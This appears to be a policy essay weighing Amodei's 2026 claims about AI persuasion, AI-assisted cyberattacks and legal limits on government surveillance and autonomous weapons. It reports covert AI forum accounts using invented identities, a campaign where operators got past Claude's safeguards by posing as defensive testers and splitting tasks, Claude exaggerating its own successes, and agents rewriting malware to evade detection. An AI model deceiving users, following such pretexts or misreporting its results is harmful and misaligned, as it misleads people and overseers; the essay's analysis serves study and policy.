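AI accounts can certainly hide without getting caught. In one field experiment, 34 of them posted more than 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. They guessed other users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts and tailored their replies to match. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the accounts' tactics, which included made-up identities and claims of personal trauma, but it doesn't measure how many minds they changed.

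Evidence is mixed on whether an AI system persuades people less when they know it is trying to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI model argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but forbidding the model to use facts and counterarguments weakened it sharply. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people's views on policy, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. People may be warier of a political campaign that wants something from them than of a chatbot correcting a factual mistake.

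Some of Amodei's critics hope to immunise the public against propaganda. He replies that such defences will only be possible with comparably powerful AI. That is too pessimistic about defences against current models. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson beforehand gives some protection. The lesson might give much less protection against a system that adapts to people's resistance.

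### Does influence build up or fade?

Most of the change in people's views disappears. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the 2025 British experiments, and about a third remained in the 2024 election study. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

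A shift of nearly 2 points from a single 14-minute chat, many months later, is still quite impressive. But Amodei is worried about an agent that never stops talking, so it matters whether repeated influence adds up. No experiment has run for long enough to say. A crude extrapolation from the covert experiment gives some idea of the range:

- If the 1-point shift repeated every eight weeks and never faded, it would reach about 6.5 points after a year and almost 20 after three.
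- If it faded at a steady rate that left 15% after ten months, about 70% of each gain would survive the next eight weeks. The total would then level off at around 3.4 points, however long the persuasion went on.

The truth could lie outside this range. Changes in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then slowly, so a small lasting part might keep growing. People might also stop listening, or become more trusting. The first case would be enough to swing most elections, but even then the large majority of people would think what they thought before.

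### How far real campaigns have reached

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind two foreign influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Its report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, called them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread far enough to prompt official denials. Their greatest success began with old-fashioned impersonation. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*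 (2026), the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news outlet covered one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI described the campaign as the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

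ChatGPT played a modest part in this. The operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

The Iranian operators relied on AI more. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. The operators' AI-written social media comments got few likes, views or replies.

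Both campaigns used AI to produce material for a mass audience, not to change minds one by one, and both did best when they borrowed the credibility of a school or a publication. OpenAI said they closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI. The campaigns are evidence that AI saves propagandists time, but they provide very little evidence about Amodei's scenario.

In the 2026 midterm elections, some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that only 1.7% of one campaign's targeted voters responded, though 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more.

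Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. Part of his case is that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in the midterms and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weak, and much less convincing than the response rate, because an advertisement made with AI works like any other and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

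### From one conversation to a whole population

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% of them reply. If all 17,000 had a full conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, about 3,600 would change their answer, or 0.36% of the voters contacted. That could decide a very close election, provided the other side wasn't doing the same thing. If the effect faded as it did in the British follow-up, it would fall to about 0.05% within a year.

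Now suppose the same million people all use one AI assistant, which covertly argues for a policy for eight weeks. A 1-point shift would change 10,000 answers, nearly three times as many as the text campaign did, because the assistant reaches everyone, even though it is the less persuasive method.

For an ordinary campaign, the cost of reaching people also offsets most of what AI saves. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) counted the cost of both getting a message to voters and getting them to accept it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives their estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI and $100 with traditional methods. That saving of 25% to 52% is useful, but far smaller than the drop in the cost of reading everyone's messages. Voters may also resent the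 attempt. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in the US and UK who were asked to imagine a campaign contacting them penalised it both for trying to persuade them and for using AI.

### A state that controls all media

Nearly all of this evidence comes from democracies, where people can ignore a chatbot, switch to another one or hear the opposite view the next day. A government that controls all media could remove these options. It could require people to use its own assistant for banking, benefits and school admissions, and block all others. That would solve the problem of reaching people, and the government would hardly need to hide its attempts to persuade them.

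A dictatorship could also suppress corrections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could increase or reduce belief. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the increase, and telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A dictatorship would have no reason to issue such corrections or instructions. Since the British participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, a state assistant could presumably get away with many lies about things people can't check for themselves.

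Personal data might help such a state train more persuasive models, a benefit that the tailoring experiments don't capture. The British researchers used more than 56,000 conversations and people's stated opinions to train their models for persuasion. A state could use billions of conversations and observe what people did afterwards. The gain might still be modest, since the same kind of training added less than 1 point to the persuasiveness of models that AI companies had already trained well.

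Other differences between these experiments and life under a dictatorship would make persuasion harder for the state. Participants had little reason to distrust the chatbot, whereas people living under a dictatorship usually know when the state is talking to them. East Germany controlled its own newspapers and broadcasters, but many of its citizens watched West German television instead. Current models are persuasive because they present facts, and they can't easily argue someone out of what they see for themselves, such as an empty shop or a cousin in prison. The state would also find it hard to measure its success, because frightened people will tell a government assistant whatever seems safe.

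Nobody has tested persuasion by an AI system that has interacted with someone since childhood and has no competitors, and no ethics board would allow a realistic trial. Amodei could be right about such a system, but neither the experiments nor his examples of attachment and delusion give a reason to expect it to convert most people to any ideology at all.

A government can stay in power without changing most people's minds. It may be enough for its opponents to lose confidence in their views and believe that nobody shares them. Current models can weaken people's confidence in their views for a few weeks at a time, and an assistant that everyone has to use could renew that effect every day.

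## How much does AI add to cyberattacks?

Only a government, or something close to one, can watch or persuade a whole population, but anyone with a computer and enough skill can attempt a cyberattack. Amodei worries that AI now supplies that skill.

To break into software, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that an outsider can use. Finding one can mean reading huge amounts of code, nearly all of it harmless. The attacker then has to write an exploit, a program that uses the mistake to gain access or control. This is often harder than finding the mistake, because modern systems have several layers of protection. Many attackers skip both steps and log in with a stolen password.

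Once attackers are inside an unfamiliar network, they have to work out how it is organized, find the accounts and databases that matter, and copy the data without anyone noticing. That can take skilled people days or weeks for each victim. AI agents can now do much of this work, and one person can run many agents at once, so a shortage of skilled people limits the number of victims much less than it used to.

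### The race between attack and repair

After someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers write and publish a patch, then wait for users to install it. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Users are exposed until they install the patch, a period known as the patch gap.

Attackers used to need much of that time to write the exploit. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more for 16 of 25 such flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested how much AI shortens this time. They gave the company's models 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours.

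These patches took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Firefox's public code. An attacker who needed 30 days would have been 11 days too late, but one who needs an hour has almost the full 19 days, plus the time people take to restart their browsers.

The same model wrote complete exploits for 8 of 21 Windows flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. These experiments cover only part of a real attack. The Firefox test used one component of the browser on its own, and the Windows flaws are useful only to an attacker who can already run programs on the machine.

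### The espionage campaign of 2025

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI-led attacks had already happened. The clearest example at the time was one that his own company, Anthropic, had disclosed two months earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

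Its operators told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. They divided the attacks into small tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At that ratio, one person could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once.

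PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics doubted the 80–90% figure. Even if the figure is right, it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much the work achieved. The group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude often exaggerated its successes, reporting passwords that didn't work and discoveries that turned out to be public information, so the operators had to check its claims. The campaign is good evidence that AI saves spies labour, but much weaker evidence that it gets them into systems they couldn't have reached before.

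Amodei expected AI to become the main way of conducting cyberattacks, and called this a "serious and unprecedented threat" to computer systems. He ranked it below biological weapons and hoped defenders could keep up, provided society invested properly in defence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in that software first. OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release of a comparable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

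Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Mythos Preview for about a month. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

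The biggest improvement was in turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, produced working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call this ability one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model for it. The skill came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a company that trains a model to program better may also make it better at hacking.

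The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

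A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

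AISI's simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview's improvement in finding flaws is less certain. Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a much larger search would find more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring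 data, but only one was real, and its severity was low.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That may go too far, because Epoch AI found signs that Mythos raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves people time. But Schneier has a good case against treating the number of flaws found as proof of a leap in ability.

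By June, Amodei was writing that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models matter strategically, both nationally and globally. He thought such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He presented cyberattack as the first serious danger to arrive, though not as a more severe one than biology, and thought biological risks might soon follow. Cyberattack was also one of four areas where he wanted compulsory testing. The test results justify taking the model's abilities seriously, but they can't show how much damage attackers will do with such abilities.

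### What attackers have done with ordinary models

Like the surveillance cases, the cyberattacks in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved only the company's less capable models. Four cases give an idea of the range:

- **Russian spies** targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised their malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the programs until it no longer did.
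- **Criminals linked to ShinyHunters**, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also collected login credentials from more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- **A Chinese-speaking group** that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month.
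- **A lone French-speaking activist** attacked European political parties and media, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The campaign ran on stolen access to AI models.

The Russian case shows how AI can weaken a standard defence. Security companies have long hindered attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. If an AI agent can build the replacements with little effort, recognising the tools delays the attackers much less.

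The students and the activist matter more for Amodei's argument about small actors. Anthropic says investigators can no longer reliably take a sophisticated operation as a sign of a well-resourced organisation. It is hard to know what these people would have managed without AI, since talented students were breaking into computers long before language models existed. Anthropic also chose unusual cases. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of the year added to existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous attacks. People chose the targets in Anthropic's cases too, unlike in the incident with OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in September.

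### Are there more successful attacks?

If AI has made attacks much easier, more of them should succeed, but the evidence for this is mixed so far. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report by the security company VulnCheck, compares the number of vulnerabilities published with the number that attackers are known to have exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number published rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025. This counts against the simplest fear, that AI turns every serious vulnerability into a worldwide disaster within hours. However, the median time between a vulnerability's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

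Garrity also found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. He concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and overhyped. The 1.3% figure supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it covers flaws that researchers found and published, often so that someone would fix them, and attackers don't publish the ones they find. Counts of exploited flaws also leave out break-ins with stolen passwords, which is how most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began. Garrity's data end in June, when few people outside Glasswing had access to Mythos Preview.

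The number of serious vulnerabilities being exploited was already rising before Mythos Preview, which makes it harder to isolate AI's effect. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before releasing it, and fixing a flaw stops every attacker from using it. Carlini and colleagues compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers became a standard tool for defence, despite early worries that they would mainly help attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

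Well-staffed organisations have had impressive early results. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

Repair is much slower where software depends on volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. The number was low partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

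Progress was still slow in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Many of the findings may also be less serious than they first appear, though someone still has to check every report. Among the flaws for which the ledger listed both Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

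Carlini and colleagues are probably right about browsers and other software that companies maintain well and update automatically. Their optimism is harder to extend to medical devices and industrial control systems, whose owners often can install updates only at fixed times or must wait for the manufacturer. For those systems, the transition could last many years.

### What would a delay buy?

Holding back a model like Mythos Preview gives selected defenders time to use it before attackers can. How much they can do in that time depends mostly on how fast they fix flaws. Anthropic estimated in May that its search of open-source software would turn up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even Anthropic's own higher count of 421 fixes in the first five months works out to about 84 a month. At that rate, fixing 3,900 would take almost four years.

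Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. A few months' delay therefore helps a company like Mozilla much more than it helps an overworked volunteer. Paying more people to check and repair open-source code would make each month of delay more useful.

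One company acting alone can't gain much time. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's first network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result Mythos Preview had achieved in April. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, developers on the trend would match it by about November. A rule that covered every developer, including those in other countries, could create a longer delay.

The delay also depends on keeping the model away from thieves. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the project, which helps more defenders but also gives thieves more targets.

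Neither a restricted release nor slower development would have stopped the attackers in Anthropic's September report, since they used models already available. Against future attackers, a restricted release would give defenders the better tool first. Slower development would delay it for both sides, but would also give maintainers more time to work through their backlog before the next jump in ability. If cyberattacks were the only concern, giving defenders exclusive early access and money for repairs would be easier to justify than a general slowdown.

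## What limits on government use of AI does he propose?

Amodei wants democratic governments to have powerful AI, because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies that have it. In his January essay, he proposes that democracies use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

He applies the rule to the four uses of AI that worry him most. He calls mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people "bright red lines" and entirely illegitimate. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with safeguards, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. Drones, for example, have been essential to Ukraine's defence. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

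Amodei spends only a few sentences on why the line belongs there. His reason seems to be that a drone can defend Taiwan, while a file on a citizen's loyalties mostly defends the government. But governments usually justify domestic surveillance as protection against terrorists, and Amodei expects AI to make terrorists more dangerous. He also warns that overreacting to that danger could lead to a surveillance state. He doesn't define "mass" or "more like" in his rule, so a government that scanned everyone's messages for bioweapon plots could claim to be following it. The rule is a reasonable statement of purpose, but a law would need much more precise terms.

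The two red lines also apply only at home. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Amodei considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad. That distinction is hard to maintain because people in democracies write to people in other countries every day.

### What the Fourth Amendment leaves open

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the police often need a warrant from a judge even for reasonable ones. The amendment applies only if something counts as a search. Since a 1967 case about a bugged telephone booth, courts have mostly decided this by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. People have one when they talk at home but generally not on a street corner, which is why Amodei thinks the government could lawfully record every conversation there.

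Data that people give to companies lost much of its protection in the 1970s. In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch traces this to two Supreme Court decisions, one about bank records and the other about dialled telephone numbers. In both, the Court reasoned that customers had voluntarily given the information to a company and could no longer expect it to stay private, a rule lawyers call the third-party doctrine. The doctrine matters more now because companies hold far more than cheques and call lists.

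*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of phone company records showing where a robbery suspect's phone had been, under a law that didn't require a full warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search and that the police generally need a warrant for such records. It reasoned that phones reveal their owners' movements automatically and that modern life is hardly possible without them. But the Court called its decision narrow and left the 1970s cases in place.

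On 29 June 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay on policy, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. The police had made Google hand over data on phones near a robbed credit union. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining even about two hours of a person's location data was a search. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that the third-party doctrine no longer covers sensitive data that people store with a digital service without wanting the company to use it.

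The legal gap is therefore smaller than when Amodei described it, but the law on his street-corner example is still unsettled. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker, five justices suggested that following someone's car for weeks could be a search even on public roads, partly because people had always assumed the police couldn't do that to everyone. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that listens to every street. But the *Chatrie* decision distinguished an older tracking case by stressing that the surveillance there had stayed on public roads.

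### How agencies buy what they would need a warrant to demand

Both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* were about data that the government had forced a company to hand over. Federal agencies have used the data broker loophole, relying on the argument that buying data is different. Resch found no court that had ruled directly on that argument.

The data often comes from ordinary phone apps. For example, a weather app asks for the phone's location, and a data broker pays the app's developer to include code that passes the location on. Brokers also collect data from advertising auctions. When an app has space for an advertisement, an automated system sends details of the phone, often including its coordinates, to many bidders, and even the losing bidders can keep those details. Venntel, a broker that supplies federal agencies, has advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices.

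These records usually carry an advertising ID instead of a name. ICE has argued that this removes any Fourth Amendment problem. Laperruque and Ringrose reject that argument because the IDs can be linked back to people. For example, it isn't hard to guess who owns a phone from the address where it stays every night.

Cameron (2026), in *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*, reports that immigration and border agencies have spent tens of millions of dollars on commercial surveillance, including a $22.8 million contract for Thomson Reuters' CLEAR database. The Border Patrol also has access to Clearview AI's collection of more than 60 billion facial images copied from public sources. The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns against the loophole, cites a working group set up for the Director of National Intelligence, which warned that nobody in the intelligence agencies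 knew precisely what the agencies had bought or how they used it.

### Closing the data broker loophole

Amodei wants Congress to close the loophole but leaves the details to others. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021, would do so by stopping law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such data. *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but that it stalled in the Senate. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass its own version.

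Members of Congress made three new attempts in 2026:

- The Government Surveillance Reform Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in March, would ban federal purchases of Americans' data. According to the Office of Sen. Mike Lee's *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, it would also require federal police to get a warrant for people's location, browsing, search and chatbot records.
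- A House bill from the same month, the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, includes the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as in committee.
- In May, the House Appropriations Committee added a ban on purchases to a spending bill. The Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026) names the four agencies it covers: the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the firearms bureau ATF. It leaves out ICE and the Border Patrol, two of the most active buyers.

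In November, more than 25 civil society groups were still asking Congress to close the loophole. Opponents of a ban, including the Biden administration in 2024, have argued that it would deprive investigators of useful data that foreign governments and private companies could still buy. That is a good reason to restrict what brokers may sell to anyone, but a weak reason to let the US government keep buying the data, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people.

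A purchase ban would also limit AI surveillance less than Amodei's account suggests. It wouldn't cover public posts, like the ones Lermen and colleagues used to identify forum users, or files the government already has, such as the bank reports that ICE searches. To protect people from what AI can infer, a law would have to restrict the analysis itself, for instance by forbidding agencies from using a model to estimate anyone's political loyalty from any source. Amodei's general call for new civil liberties laws could include such a rule, but he doesn't propose one.

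Still, a ban would make mass surveillance harder, and Congress could pass it without waiting for agreement about AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) argues that limiting the government's power over its citizens means closing loopholes older than AI, and that this doesn't require restricting AI progress. If that is right, Amodei's fears about domestic surveillance support privacy law much more than they support slower AI development.

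### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get those messages too, and the FBI can then search them for information about Americans without a warrant. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022 but about a third more than in 2024.

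The law expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations stay in force until they expire. A special court reportedly approved the latest authorisation in March, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, if Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, supported by evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

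Some supporters want to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if renewal waits until next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

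The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. The House rejected such a rule in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published the case against it, which is that the Constitution doesn't always require a warrant for searches meant to gather foreign intelligence. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) also reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That figure shows the value of the whole programme, but not of searching it for information about Americans without a warrant. Supporters of the rule can point to a 2025 federal court ruling, cited by Cameron, that the warrantless searches were unconstitutional.

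Amodei mentions FISA only as one of the existing civil liberties protections, and proposes no change to Section 702. AI could weaken even a strict warrant rule. The expired law defined a query as using search terms to retrieve communications, which covers an FBI agent typing in an American's name, but it is less clear whether it would cover an AI system that read the entire collection and flagged whatever looked suspicious.

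### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. It forbids scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated harm, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based only on their personality or profile. It also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, which is how Clearview AI built the database the Border Patrol uses. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need approval from a court or an independent authority.

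The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's political opinions from biometric data, such as their faces. This resembles Amodei's red line on surveillance but doesn't cover inferences from what people write, his main concern. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service, the kind of agency most likely to build what Amodei fears, could escape the bans altogether. His rule is much less detailed but is meant to apply to intelligence services too.

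### A right to equally capable AI

In June, Amodei proposed that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case. If a tax agency used a frontier model to look for mistakes in someone's accounts, that person could use an equally good one to check the agency's claims. He suggested basing this right on administrative law, the constitutional guarantee of due process, or the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer.

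The Sixth Amendment is the narrowest of these, because it applies only to criminal prosecutions. People facing deportation may hire a lawyer, but the government generally doesn't have to pay for one. Whether the government must pay would also matter for a right to equal AI, because permission to use a model is of little use to someone who can't afford it. AI companies, including Anthropic, would presumably be paid to supply the models.

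Even with equally capable models, the government would have an advantage, because it would often have more data and could afford to run its model for longer. The proposal could also conflict with keeping dangerous models away from the public. If prosecutors used a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview, the defendant would be entitled to a model just as capable. A court could provide supervised access to one, or prosecutors could use a weaker model.

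This is still one of Amodei's more original ideas, and could make many ordinary disputes with the government fairer. It would do little against secret surveillance, because people can't contest something they don't know about.

### Autonomous weapons at home

Amodei sees no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans. These weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Posse Comitatus Act generally stops the federal military from acting as a police force, though Congress has allowed exceptions, including for insurrections. The act doesn't apply to ordinary police departments, and Amodei wants a ban on using these weapons against Americans to cover them too.

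The main difficulty with the ban is defining autonomy. A police force could have one officer approve hundreds of targets that a machine had chosen, and claim that a human made every decision. To prevent this, the ban would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs, or how many weapons one person may supervise. A military that owned such weapons for foreign wars could also defy the ban and use them against its own citizens. The ban would give soldiers and officials a clear legal reason to refuse, but refusing would only have an effect if the weapons still needed their cooperation.

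That is why Amodei also wants these weapons to be subject to oversight by more than the person giving the orders. A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to recognise and respond to legitimate oversight, such as court orders and legislation. He is open to using both.

An off switch is hard to design because drones can lose contact with the court. If they keep fighting, someone who wants to ignore the court only has to cut the connection. If they stop, an enemy can disable the whole army by jamming its radio signals. It might be possible to use different settings at home and abroad, but whoever controlled the settings would have a great deal of power.

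Courts also act more slowly than drones, and American judges have often been reluctant to interfere in military decisions. Courts would be better suited to approving or forbidding a type of operation in advance than to stopping an attack in progress. Congress could require its own approval before anyone activated such a force inside the country.

Training the weapons to respond to oversight avoids the problem of a lost connection, but the AI system might then have to decide whom to obey. During an attempted seizure of power, for example, the president and the courts might each claim to be acting lawfully. Nobody has shown that developers can train a model to make that decision reliably, or that the people in power couldn't retrain it. Even so, a weapon that might refuse an illegal order is safer than one that never would. For AI advice on strategy, Amodei asks for scrutiny and guardrails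 but doesn't explain how they would work.

### A constitutional amendment and crimes against humanity

Amodei says he might support a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses, but suggests no wording. An amendment would be harder for a hostile government to undo than an ordinary law. It would also be extremely hard to pass, because it normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states. The most recent amendment took effect in 1992, about 200 years after Congress proposed it. If powerful AI arrives within the next few years, as Amodei expects, an amendment would almost certainly come too late to be the first protection against these abuses.

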